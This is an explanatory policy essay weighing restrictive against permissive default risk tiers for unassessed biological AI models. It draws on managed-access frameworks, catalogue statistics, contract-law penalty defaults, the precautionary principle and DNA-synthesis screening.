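# Default tier placement for unassessed biological AI models

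## Biological AI models, risk tiers and what "unassessed" means

Biological AI models learn from biological data, such as protein sequences, genomes or laboratory measurements, to predict or design something biological. Researchers use them to work out the shapes of proteins, look for drugs and plan vaccines. Most seem to pose little danger, but a few might help someone make a virus or toxin more harmful. Biosecurity researchers have therefore proposed risk tiers, which tie a model's estimated danger to rules on who may use it and how. Someone has to assess a model to put it in the proper tier, and hardly any models have been assessed. A tier scheme therefore needs a default rule for where to place unassessed models.

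### What the models do and who builds them

The easiest examples of biological AI models are those that work with proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. A protein's shape largely determines what it does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts this shape from the amino acid sequence. RFdiffusion generates a structure to meet a researcher's requirement, such as binding to a certain target. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, generates whole new sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes one of these, a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with its closest known relative. Biologists use fluorescent proteins as glowing labels inside cells.

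A chatbot can decline a dangerous request, but a protein or DNA model generally takes in a sequence or structure and returns another. Chan and colleagues point out that such a model cannot recognize the user's intent and so cannot refuse. This is a large part of why proposals for governing these models focus on who has access to them.

Biological AI models raise worries about misuse because of the same abilities that make them useful. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), Sarah Carter, a science policy consultant, and Greg Butchello of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, give a typical example: a tool that forecasts how deadly an emerging virus is, or how readily it spreads. The forecasts can guide vaccine developers, but they could also help somebody design a worse variant.

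Universities produced the vast majority of the 1,196 models catalogued in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which the research group Epoch AI published in February 2026. The catalogue covers models released since September 2024, and companies are prominent only among the 72 that Epoch AI singled out as notable. The United States and China account for more than half of the models, and 249 of the 865 with known institutions came from international collaborations. Building a model can take few resources. The smallest training runs in the catalogue took about a day on a single graphics processor, and 253 of the models are fine-tunes, which are existing models trained further on a smaller set of data. Epoch AI acknowledges that the catalogue underrepresents pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies, which build models in-house and seldom publish them.

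These groups are known for releasing everything openly. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, written for the research institute GovAI soon after the EU passed its AI Act, Halstead held that anyone could download, modify and run the vast majority of cutting-edge biological tools. But in Epoch AI's newer catalogue, 58% of models come with open code for running them and 46% with open training data, while only about 23% have open weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them and the code to run them has the full model. The 23% figure is probably too low, because Epoch AI counted a model's weights as open only if its paper explicitly said so, and a paper can link to a code repository without mentioning that the weights are inside.

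Unpublished weights also offer limited protection. Carter and Butchello note that if the code and training data are both public, a competent user with enough computing power can train an equivalent model. The computing cost may be prohibitive for a very large model, but it isn't for the many small ones.

There are good reasons for this openness. Biologists want to check and build on one another's results, and most scientific journals and many funders require authors to share data and tools. Developers told Carter and Butchello in interviews that they had to negotiate with publishers over what they could withhold. Chan and colleagues observe, however, that developers frequently choose openness "by default rather than by deliberate risk assessment". Once copies of the weights are in circulation, the developer cannot recall them, and anyone who has them can remove any safeguard built into the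 model.

### What a tier changes in practice

Developers mainly give people access to a model by letting them download it or by running it as a hosted service, which keeps the model on a server and lets people send it queries. Programmers reach a hosted service through an interface called an API. Some developers do both. Google DeepMind lets anyone query a version of AlphaFold 3 through its service, and lets people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation download the weights. EvolutionaryScale offers ESM3 through an API and has openly released only a smaller version.

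Carter and Butchello turned this practice into a general scheme with four risk levels. Their table shows who should get which kind of access.

| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Identifiable, legitimate users who have a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
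| 4 (high) | Identifiable, legitimate users whose specific project requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users who have a reason to use the tool |

Releasing open weights to everyone is acceptable only at level 1. From level 2 upward, users of a hosted model face the check that people downloading a model face one level lower. This check is more lenient because the host can notice strange patterns of queries, keep filters in place and follow up with users. It can do none of this once someone has downloaded the model.

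A doctoral student who wants a level 1 model can simply download it. At level 2, the developer checks that her email address or phone number works and that she belongs to a relevant institution. An institutional email address is normally enough. At level 3, someone calls her or looks at her government identification, and checks for publications, conference papers or some other link to the scientific community. At level 4, she also shows documents such as a grant, and the developer may contact a colleague who knows the project. A level 2 licence lets her share the model only with other identifiable, legitimate users, and level 3 and 4 licences forbid her to share it. Carter and Butchello offer these checks as examples and expect decisions to depend ultimately on good-faith judgement.

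An example of a level 1 model is one that scores whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules. A level 2 example is a broad foundation model trained on very diverse protein or genome sequences but not validated experimentally. A level 3 example is a model that redesigns a virus commonly used to deliver gene therapy so that the patient's existing immunity does not block it. A level 4 example is a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens, which its developers validated with new laboratory data on what different variants do.

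Other schemes define the classes differently. Chan and colleagues rank capabilities from low to high risk and raise the class depending on circumstances. They rate protein design as moderate risk by itself, but higher when the user also has access to DNA synthesis. The NTI table has the advantage of showing exactly what changes for a user when a model moves up or down a class.

### What "unassessed" means, and how common it is

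An assessment is a documented examination of whether a model could help someone cause serious biological harm. It can range from an expert's review of the model's published paper to laboratory tests. An unassessed model has had no such examination.

"Unassessed" describes the evidence about a model, not its risk. An unassessed model may be one that any specialist would guess is harmless, such as a tool that predicts which small molecules bind to which proteins, or it may be dangerous without anyone knowing. Models that have been assessed and found harmful are a separate category. Reviewers for the Global Risk Index, which RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarises, examined 57 leading tools and marked 13 of them "Red", for high concern. Treating an unassessed model as though it had been marked Red, or as though it had passed, is a policy choice.

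Epoch AI counted risk assessments and risk-related evaluations separately. It defined a risk assessment as a formal process before release, such as modelling possible threats or consulting biosecurity experts, and a risk-related evaluation as a test of whether the model can perform a worrying task. It applied both definitions strictly, so a paper's statement that the benefits outweigh the risks did not count. Of the 1,196 models, 2.5% had a documented risk assessment, 2.3% had a reported evaluation, and 3% had at least one of the two.

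Even these figures overstate how much of the field has been assessed, because the catalogue includes the leading AI companies' general-purpose language models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, for which risk assessment is now routine. These account for 60% of the models with risk assessments, so only about a dozen of the 30 or so models that make up the 2.5% are specialised biological models or research tools.

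Developers can add safeguards to a model without assessing it, and safeguards are about as rare as assessments. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 3.2% of all models, and for 1.4% (roughly 17) of those that are not frontier language models. The usual safeguards in the latter group are safety techniques applied after training and the removal of dangerous sequences from the training data. For example, Evo 2, a large DNA model, was trained without certain viral sequences. If a model's weights are public, a user can undo much of this by fine-tuning it on the missing data, so a safeguard does not show that a model is safe.

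Some of the remaining 97% may have been examined without anyone writing it up. Language models also did most of the reading for the catalogue. The authors checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard, which removes false positives but would not catch safeguards the language models missed. Such errors are unlikely to account for more than a few percentage points.

BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a think tank's digest of the international report of that name, gives an earlier figure of 3% with any safeguard among 375 biological tools. The proportion barely differs in a later catalogue three times the size. Aharony (2026), in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, still pointed to Epoch AI's catalogue in late August, but warned that a catalogue can record that a model exists, how large it is and whether its weights are available without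 necessarily revealing what the model enables people to do. RAND is building an observatory to track new tools continuously, but described it as still in development.

Fine-tuning further blurs the "unassessed" category. Suppose a developer assesses a general protein model and finds it harmless, then another group fine-tunes it on data about one family of viruses. The new model can do things the first could not, and the original assessment doesn't cover them. A fifth of the catalogue consists of fine-tunes, so a count of assessed models is of little use for judging the models derived from them.

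### Why some starting tier is unavoidable

The NTI table has no row for models whose risk is unknown. Once a model is trained, either everyone can download it or not everyone can, so one of the four rows will describe it whether or not anybody consulted the table. If a scheme has no rule for unassessed models, developers will follow their usual practice, which in much of the field is to publish the model.

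A fifth class called "unassessed" would still need its own entry under "who may download", and that entry would be the starting tier. Waiting for an assessment also places the model in a tier, because in the meantime the developer either restricts it by holding it back or opens it by publishing it. A scheme need not use a single default for every model. Carter and Butchello, for example, give developers who lack a full assessment some guidance for estimating a level themselves. Such an estimate is still a starting tier, but it varies from model to model.

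Any default rule can place a model too low or too high. If a model that belongs at level 4 starts at level 1, anyone can download it, and the copies can't be recalled if it is later found to be dangerous. If a model that belongs at level 1 starts at level 4, a student must produce grant documents to use something harmless, or gives up and uses something worse.

Suppose there are N unassessed models and a share p of them are dangerous. If all of them start open, pN dangerous models are left unrestricted and no harmless ones are restricted. If all of them start restricted, and people obey the rule, no dangerous models are left open, but (1 − p)N harmless ones are restricted needlessly. A middle default produces milder forms of both errors. If every model started at level 2, anybody with a plausible affiliation could download a dangerous one, and users of a harmless one would have to pass an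 email check. Changing the default trades one kind of error for the other without changing p.

Assessment can in principle correct mistaken default placements one model at a time, but at the rates Epoch AI found, it would correct very few. About 97 models in 100 would stay in their starting tier permanently unless the scheme itself led to many more assessments. The default placement rule therefore deserves more argument than the criteria for the tiers, which would determine the placement of a few dozen models.

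### Where unassessed models start in late 2026

The published schemes are voluntary, so the starting tier depends on what the law requires. Carter and Butchello call their guidance "not prescriptive" and address it to funders, developers and hosting platforms, hoping that governments will later add incentives. Chan and colleagues present their tiers as a heuristic for coordinating governance.

The United States requires very little of biological AI models. No federal legislation has established broad regulatory authority over the use of AI in the biological sciences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated on 16 November. Two White House policies from 2026 are relevant. The July policy on high-risk life sciences research applies to plans to create or modify a biological agent in certain dangerous ways, including plans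 generated by a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including the development of models, unless an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern, is involved. The policy also sets up an interagency group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), but this monitoring does not assign models to tiers.

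The policy of 5 November requires anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who check both the customer and the sequence. The Congressional Research Service notes that the duties fall on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on the developers of AI models. The policy might stop a dangerous design from being made into a physical molecule, whatever the tier of the model that produced it, but it does not affect who may download the model.

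In December 2025 testimony, Pannu (2025) asked Congress to go further by giving a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, authority to define "the narrow subset of biological AI models that pose societal risks". Eleven months later, the Congressional Research Service briefing listed several bills on AI and biology that members had introduced, but none that had become law. In Europe, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's duties on biological risk fall on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Those duties therefore don't cover most specialised biological models.

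A university group that finishes a model in December 2026 can therefore, in most cases, release the weights immediately without asking permission, and its journal or funder may require it to share them. In the NTI table, the model starts at level 1. Some developers, such as Google DeepMind and EvolutionaryScale, have held back anyway, but under their own policies, which don't bind anyone else. Starting unassessed models at a higher level would change current practice.

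## The case for starting unassessed models in a restrictive tier

Under a restrictive start, an unassessed model would begin at, for example, level 3 or 4 of the NTI table and stay there until someone produced evidence that it belonged lower. A university group could no longer publish a new model's weights without asking anyone. The burden of proof would fall on whoever wants the model opened up, usually the developer.

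Supporters have four main arguments for this. The arguments are fairly independent, so someone can reject one and still accept the others.

### Published weights cannot be recalled

If a lab keeps a new model on its own server and a review a year later finds it harmless, the lab can publish the weights then, after losing a year of wider use. If the lab publishes the weights at the start and the review finds that the model can help someone make a virus spread more easily, the lab can take down its download page but can't delete the copies other people have made. Restricting the model first lets the lab choose later whether to publish, which is a reason to start that way even when the model is probably harmless. The strength of that reason depends on how often unassessed models are dangerous and how much damage they could do.

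A developer who keeps a model's weights private can also respond to misuse. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, disclosed in September that it had disrupted five potential attempts to use its models in ways that could support bioweapons development. It could hardly have done this if the users had been running Claude on their own machines. But Anthropic also warned that state actors of concern "routinely evade our access controls", so hosting a model gives its developer only partial control.

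The argument has weak points. A restriction stays in place until somebody lifts it, but academic groups disband, students graduate, and few people go back to reassess a three-year-old model. A restrictive start also does nothing about models that are already released. According to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of the International AI Safety Report, 61.5% of the top-performing biological tools with high misuse potential are fully open source. Lost research time is also irreversible, at least for a patient whose drug arrives late.

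### The developer knows most about the model

The developer of a biological AI model is better placed than an outside reviewer to find out whether it is dangerous. The developer already has the code running and knows which sequences were included in the training data, which were left out, and what happened in unpublished experiments. A reviewer would first have to find the model among the roughly one thousand in a catalogue like Epoch AI's, then get it working and guess at what the developer hasn't disclosed. Environmental regulators face the same problem with factories. Karkkainen (2006), in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, observes that the regulated company often doesn't have the information a regulator needs but is "the party best situated to produce it".

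However, developers may know their model well without knowing how someone could misuse it. A group that writes protein-folding software may not include anyone who knows what makes a virus transmissible. Lu and Lewis, in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, add that computer tests alone can't fully assess what a generative biological model produces, because someone has to make and test the molecules. They warn that giving developers this responsibility can burden innovation, and they prefer centralized assessments of what models can do. Developers' knowledge of their models is therefore a better reason to have them disclose data, results and intended use than to have them make the final judgement about risk.

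### A harsh default draws out evidence

The third argument comes from contract law, where courts fill gaps in contracts with default rules. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that it is sometimes better to choose a rule that one party would dislike than the rule most parties would have wanted, because the party that dislikes the rule then has a reason to raise the issue. They called such a rule a penalty default.

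Their main example was Hadley v. Baxendale, an 1854 English case. A miller sued a shipper over the late delivery of a replacement crankshaft and asked for the profits the mill had lost. The court refused because the shipper hadn't known about the special circumstances. Under this rule, a miller with an unusual amount at stake must tell the shipper beforehand or bear the loss. The rule is "information-forcing" because it gets the miller to reveal something that only the miller knows. Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, notes that scholars have argued over which rules, if any, qualify.

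Starting unassessed models in a restrictive tier would give developers an incentive to have them assessed. Let *d* be how much more a developer values an open release than a restricted one, *c* the cost of an assessment, and *q* the chance that the model passes. Under a permissive start, the developer already has the open release, so an assessment costs *c* and carries a 1 − *q* chance of losing *d*, for an average loss of *c* + (1 − *q*)*d*. Under a restrictive start, the developer gains *d* if the model passes, so an assessment brings an average gain of *qd* − *c*. If *d* is 100, *c* is 10 and *q* is 0.9, the assessment brings an average loss of 20 under a permissive start and an average gain of 80 under a restrictive one.

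A developer who privately expects the model to fail has a low *q* and won't apply, so the model stays restricted, as it should. Unfortunately, a harmless model with a small audience also stays restricted. If *d* is only 8, for example, the developer has no reason to spend 10 on an assessment.

Wagner (2004) argues in *Commons Ignorance* that US environmental law has long had the first of these incentive structures. The law doesn't require companies to assess the harm they might do, and it penalizes those that assess it anyway by regulating them more, so companies have a strong incentive to keep quiet.

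Karkkainen's leading example of the opposite approach is Proposition 65, which California voters passed in 1986. It requires businesses to warn anyone they expose to a listed carcinogen or reproductive toxin, unless they can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. For carcinogens, this means no more than one extra cancer per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. Penalties run up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and private citizens can sue. Most polluters could not do the risk calculations, but they could escape liability by meeting a numerical standard once the state had set one. Industry therefore had an unusual reason to hand over toxicity data and help write the standards. California set nearly 300 of them, far faster and more cheaply than conventional regulators do.

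Proposition 65 is an imperfect precedent for a restrictive start. It applies only to chemicals that California has already listed as hazardous, so unstudied chemicals carry no duty to warn and in effect get a permissive start. Critics also call the law draconian, and campaigners failed to pass similar laws in several other states.

The Endangered Species Act shows how a harsh default can fail. The Act bars landowners from damaging the habitat of listed species, and in 1982 Congress let them apply for permits if they drew up a conservation plan. For years few did, because plans were expensive, permits were uncertain and the government rarely enforced the ban. In the 1990s Bruce Babbitt, the interior secretary, made the threat of enforcement credible, and by September 2001 there were more than 360 plans covering 30 million acres. Some landowners thought this looked like extortion, and Karkkainen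 concedes that it comes close. A restrictive starting tier for AI models would need both credible enforcement and an affordable way for developers to move their models out of it. Otherwise many models would stay restricted and developers would produce very little evidence.

### Other life-science work gets checked first

Bettelheim and Owens cite researchers from Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and other universities, who warned in *Science* that developers often release biological models without basic safety assessments. The researchers said that other parts of the life sciences wouldn't tolerate this.

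The rules for handling microbes are a good comparison for unassessed models. The US National Institutes of Health guidelines (NIH, 2024) cover genetic engineering at any institution that receives NIH funding for such work. They sort microbes into four risk groups. Group 1 microbes don't cause disease in healthy adults, while Group 4 microbes are likely to cause serious or lethal disease that doctors usually can't prevent or treat. The guidelines list many of the known pathogens in Groups 2 to 4, but no list can be complete. Under the guidelines, an unlisted microbe is "not automatically or implicitly classified in RG1" (Group 1). Researchers must first assess its risk from what they know of its properties and its listed relatives.

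This rule leaves an unlisted microbe without a group until someone has looked at it, so the microbe doesn't start in Group 4 either. The guidelines are stricter about organisms built from several sources. Researchers should initially assume that every sequence works as it did in its original host, and it may be prudent to start from the highest risk group among the sources. The guidelines also exempt large classes of routine experiments, such as most work with a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, so the burden of proof falls mainly on unfamiliar work.

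NIH plans to replace these guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, contains a draft policy that keeps the rule on unlisted microbes in almost the same words. The draft would also require NIH's approval, as well as a local committee's, before anyone works with a novel agent that has no recommended containment level. Its definition of "novel" includes organisms generated with synthetic biology and AI. Under the draft, a lab would need federal permission to build an AI-designed virus with no recommended containment level, but publishing the model that designed the virus would generally require no permission.

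That difference matters somewhat, because a file can't infect a lab worker as a virus can, and someone would have to get a design past DNA suppliers to turn it into a virus. But the comparison with microbes shows that biologists already accept that a microbe isn't necessarily safe just because it's not on the list.

### Which precautionary principle this needs

This reasoning resembles the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators shouldn't wait for proof of harm before acting. *The Precautionary Principle* (2006), a post on a trade law blog, quotes a weak and a strong version from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In the weak version, the absence of conclusive proof "should not be a ground for refusing to regulate". In the strong version, if an activity poses a risk of significant damage and there is much uncertainty about that risk, regulators should prevent the activity "unless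 and until" scientific evidence shows that the damage won't occur.

The weak version doesn't justify a restrictive start. It allows a regulator to restrict a model on suggestive evidence, but it is consistent with leaving all other models open. A restrictive start applies to models with no evidence in either direction, so it needs the strong version's reversed burden of proof. A restrictive start is still less strict than the strong version in one respect, because a researcher with a suitable project can get the model even at level 4.

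In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that the strong version of the principle should be rejected "because it leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against unproven risks rules out every option. For example, publishing Carter and Butchello's virus-forecasting tool might help an attacker, and restricting it might slow down a vaccine. Nobody can rule out either harm, so the strong principle forbids both publishing and restricting the tool.

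Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong version as a way of shifting the burden of proof on safety, so that companies know they must research the risks they create. This is close to the penalty default argument. It explains why it might be useful to put the burden on developers, but it doesn't quite answer Sunstein, because restriction also has risks that no one has disproved.

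A better reply is to narrow the precautionary principle. In an article for the Cato Institute, Sunstein notes that the weak version covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage, while the strong version has no such limit. One can combine that limit with the strong version's reversed burden of proof, and apply the result only to harms that are both catastrophic and irreversible. An engineered pandemic would qualify, but a year's delay to most protein research would not, though it would be a real loss. The narrowed principle therefore points towards restriction.

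I think this reply mostly works, but it leaves two problems. The first is that natural pandemics are also catastrophic, so delaying vaccine research could sometimes be a reason against restriction. Managed access reduces this problem because vaccine developers would generally pass the checks, though some would give up or lack the right paperwork. The second, harder problem is deciding which threats to take seriously. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists how plausible a threat must be to warrant precaution as an open question. If any imaginable catastrophe is enough, the principle would restrict almost all biological software. If there must be a specific sign of danger, someone has to examine the model first, and the starting tier will depend on what they find.

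### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025

Two large AI companies have already applied precautionary defaults to their own general-purpose models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy calls for the stricter standard when a model reaches certain capability thresholds, or when the company hasn't established that the model is far enough below them. Anthropic had determined that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3. Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests, and Anthropic concluded in its report that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3.

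The protections included classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights from theft. In line with the irreversibility argument, it said it would keep testing the model and might remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

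In July 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* rated ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks by itself, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. The rating is meant for models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do so but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher as saying that releasing the model without such precautions would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI gave the same precautionary reason for rating the main reasoning model in GPT-5 as High.

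The practice seems to have continued. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes a safety approach similar to that of earlier models in the series. Bettelheim and Owens reported in September that Anthropic's latest models still restrict biological queries that people could misuse. It is less clear whether the companies still see these safeguards as a precaution or now as a response to a known danger.

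### How far the examples carry over to a small academic model

NTI's *Risky Business* praises OpenAI's approach as an example for AI developers "across industry and academia". This is optimistic for academia. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was dealing with an unassessed model. Anthropic had tested Opus 4 at length and found the results inconclusive, whereas a typical university group has no results. The companies also kept their products on sale to everyone and blocked only certain answers. A protein model can't refuse a request, and a group without the money to run a server can't filter its output, so its main way to restrict the model is to withhold the weights. The same precaution therefore deprives the academic group's users of much more.

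The group is also unlikely to keep testing. Anthropic had staff to re-examine Opus 4 and a commercial reason to lift any protection that annoyed customers. A provisional restriction on a doctoral student's model could easily become permanent.

The NIH rule is a closer fit. It already applies to universities, which have biosafety committees to review the work, and NIH can enforce it by withholding grants. It initially requires only a reasoned assessment by the researcher, which needn't involve new experiments. A funder could require the same of anyone about to publish a biological model. But a committee judging an unlisted microbe can compare it with a long list of known pathogens, which scientists compiled over decades of observing their effects on people. A committee judging an unfamiliar model would have little to compare it with beyond the 13 tools that RAND's reviewers marked Red.

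## The case for starting unassessed models in a permissive tier

Under a permissive start, an unassessed model begins at level 1 of the NTI table, where anyone may download it, and stays there until someone produces evidence that it is dangerous. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restriction, such as a regulator or funder. Most university groups already work this way, so defenders of the permissive start have usually argued for it by objecting to proposals for managed access. The main defenders would still accept limits on a model shown to be dangerous.

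### Most models have no plausible path to mass harm

A blanket restriction would treat software that scores how well drug molecules bind to proteins the same way as a model trained on pandemic viruses. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST asked for views on the safety of biological AI models. Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) replied in *Response to NIST Request for Information*, with help from members of Rosetta Commons, a consortium of more than 100 laboratories that develop protein design software, including RFdiffusion. They wrote that trying to evaluate every model would be "both impractical and unnecessary" and that evaluators should concentrate on the models most likely to help someone create, for instance, a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

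*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) questioned whether there was good evidence of danger from any current model. It found the published research new, often speculative, and weak or vague in its methods. Peppin and colleagues knew of no case in which someone had misused a biological AI model to cause real harm, and they thought the models were less capable than people feared. AlphaFold, for example, cannot account for acidity or temperature, and its predicted structures are less useful to drug designers than measured ones. Turning a design into a pathogen also takes laboratory skill, money and staff, so they expected the risk to come mainly from states and other sophisticated groups. Such groups could often train their own models, so a restrictive tier would mostly slow down everyone else.

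Some supporters of new controls want them to be narrow. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes limits on access to the riskiest pathogen data, but acknowledges that past oversight has been cumbersome and recommends keeping the vast majority of biological data easy to obtain.

Supporters of a restrictive start can agree that most models are harmless, but they worry about the exceptions. The Global Risk Index reviewers marked some leading tools Red. Peppin and colleagues also called it "irresponsible" to dismiss the risk, and urged researchers to pay more attention to specialised biological models than to general-purpose ones.

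### Nobody has agreed what "shown safe" means

*Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a white paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, makes the most detailed case against managed access. Rivera's main complaint is that nobody has given developers clear threat models, which spell out who might misuse a tool, what they would do with it and what else they would need. Without these, Rivera argues, developers can't tell which models should have managed access, who should run it or whom to let in. Rivera concludes that managed access is not the most appropriate control "at this time".

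Curtis and colleagues add that no single test could cover the field. The refusal tests that evaluators use on chatbots don't suit these models, because a structure predictor that withheld some structures would not be doing its job. The models also differ widely in their inputs and outputs. For example, RFdiffusion produces a protein backbone, while ProteinMPNN takes a backbone and returns amino acid sequences that might fold into it. Curtis and colleagues knew of four developers who had examined the risks of their own models, and none had decided beforehand which result would call for restrictions.

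The penalty default argument relies on developers wanting to get their models out of the restrictive tier. It has a serious problem if no one has defined what counts as a pass, because developers then have little reason to expect one and will sensibly skip the assessment. Their models can stay restricted indefinitely, and the default produces no evidence about whether they are safe.

Without an agreed standard for what counts as dangerous, a regulator may be unable to show that a model is dangerous, so a model placed in the permissive tier "until shown dangerous" could stay there indefinitely. A restrictive default has the opposite problem, since it could keep safe models restricted indefinitely. Defenders of the permissive default therefore need a further reason to prefer their kind of failure, and for most of them it is the value of open research.

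### Biologists check and extend each other's models

In 2024 *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper without the model's code. Rivera recounts the open letter that followed, in which researchers complained that the peer reviewers hadn't had the code either. Google DeepMind's server accepted ten jobs a day from each user and handled only a fixed list of small molecules, so outsiders couldn't test the paper's claims properly. The letter also warned that other groups would waste time rebuilding the model. Researchers had already rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as OpenFold.

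A hosted service also stops researchers from building on a model, because they need the weights to fine-tune it on, say, measurements of how mutations affect a protein's stability. Curtis and colleagues point to published advances that depended on access to the internals of earlier models. They add that a small academic group may have no means of running access controls, in which case the model may end up available to nobody. Rivera also notes that such groups may lack the necessary servers and staff, and doubts that model developers are equipped to judge which applicants are trustworthy.

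Both papers stress defensive work. Curtis and colleagues mention a COVID-19 vaccine, approved in South Korea and the United Kingdom, that is based on computationally designed proteins. They also mention EVEscape, a model that forecasts how viruses will mutate to escape immunity. Vaccine developers often need the same abilities that worry biosecurity experts. A model that predicts how tightly a coronavirus binds to human cells could help identify a more dangerous variant or a treatment.

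Some researchers also distrust safety justifications for withholding models. Google DeepMind cited safety when it withheld the weights of AlphaMissense, which predicts the effects of mutations, but some protein designers suspected a commercial motive. When a DeepMind employee said after the open letter that the AlphaFold 3 weights would be released within six months, people wondered how serious the original reasons for withholding them had been. In a survey by Curtis and colleagues, most of the 51 people who answered the question did not find such safety justifications credible. The survey was small, and about three quarters of the responses came from a single conference in Denmark. About half of the respondents had also come across a paper whose safety implications concerned them.

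These arguments are strongest against a rule that would let users reach models only through a server. Carter and Butchello let suitable users download the full model at every level, so a vetted researcher could still examine, test and fine-tune it. But their licences forbid sharing at levels 3 and 4, which would be awkward in a field where so many models are fine-tunes of others. A doctoral student could improve a level 3 model for her thesis and then be unable to share her version.

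### Someone still has to make the virus

In March 2024, protein designers published a joint statement on the responsible use of AI. The Decoder quotes them as saying that "no computationally designed protein can cause real-world harm unless it is physically produced". They concluded that DNA synthesis was the key checkpoint, because making a designed protein generally starts with ordering the DNA that encodes it.

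A checkpoint at the DNA supplier has a large advantage over a tier system because it can catch a dangerous design whichever model produced it, even if that model was never assessed, came from another country or was downloaded years ago. It also doesn't restrict harmless computational work. Curtis and colleagues argue that open models would improve the checkpoint, since suppliers could use them to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does.

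The existing checkpoint, suppliers' screening of orders, has gaps. The federal guidance on screening dates from 2010 and was voluntary. Edward You, who represented the FBI in drafting it, writes in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that the drafters addressed customers' intentions much less than sequences. Rivera reports that private tests found some suppliers' screening inadequate, and that several popular screening programs missed more than 10% of dangerous sequences that AI had redesigned, until their makers updated them. In laboratory tests of such redesigned proteins, simple proteins often still worked but enzymes failed, according to Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026). The White House policy of November 2026 covers only buyers with federal life sciences funding. GovAI's *A Biosafety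 Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will increase the number of hobbyists and poorly resourced laboratories working at the margins of the usual safety rules.

Suppose a group has a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding at each of three steps: designing a pathogen, making it and releasing it effectively. Its overall chance is 1 in 1,000. A model that raises the first chance to 1 in 2 raises the overall chance to 1 in 200. The later steps keep the overall chance low, but they don't reduce this fivefold increase. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) use similar reasoning against Peppin and colleagues in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, though they admit that these judgements are subjective.

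Proponents of a permissive tier can use the same arithmetic. DNA screening that stops nine orders in ten would cut the chance from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000, which is lower than before the model existed. This holds only if screening catches AI designs about as well as ordinary ones. If the model also helps the group disguise its order, a single release improves the group's odds at two steps. The most important technical question for this argument is therefore probably how well suppliers can recognise unfamiliar designs.

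Rivera doesn't think physical controls are enough by themselves. The white paper calls DNA screening one layer among several, says screening comes late in the process, and also recommends measures during a model's development.

### Other countries can build the same models

If US funders kept new models in a restrictive tier, a laboratory in another country could train an equivalent and publish it. Attackers would then download that model, and American biologists would either do the same or move somewhere they could work freely. The United States would lose some research and remain about as exposed to attack as before.

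Restricting an unassessed model may do little to stop other groups from building something similar. Epoch AI's catalogue shows that many groups outside the United States build biological AI models, and OpenFold, a reproduction of AlphaFold 2, shows that outsiders can rebuild even a famous one. Some useful models are also very small. Curtis and colleagues describe GEMME as one of the most effective tools for predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, and say that a typical laptop can train it in minutes. No tier could keep a model like that from a competent group.

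The argument is weaker for large models, which cost more to train and need rarer data. It also assumes that other governments won't adopt similar rules. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Axios that the United States should set up its own system and aim for international harmonization, as countries do with other scientific safety rules. Qureshi and colleagues expect European rules to influence other jurisdictions. The argument is still a prediction, and there is little evidence to test it against while the published tier schemes remain voluntary.

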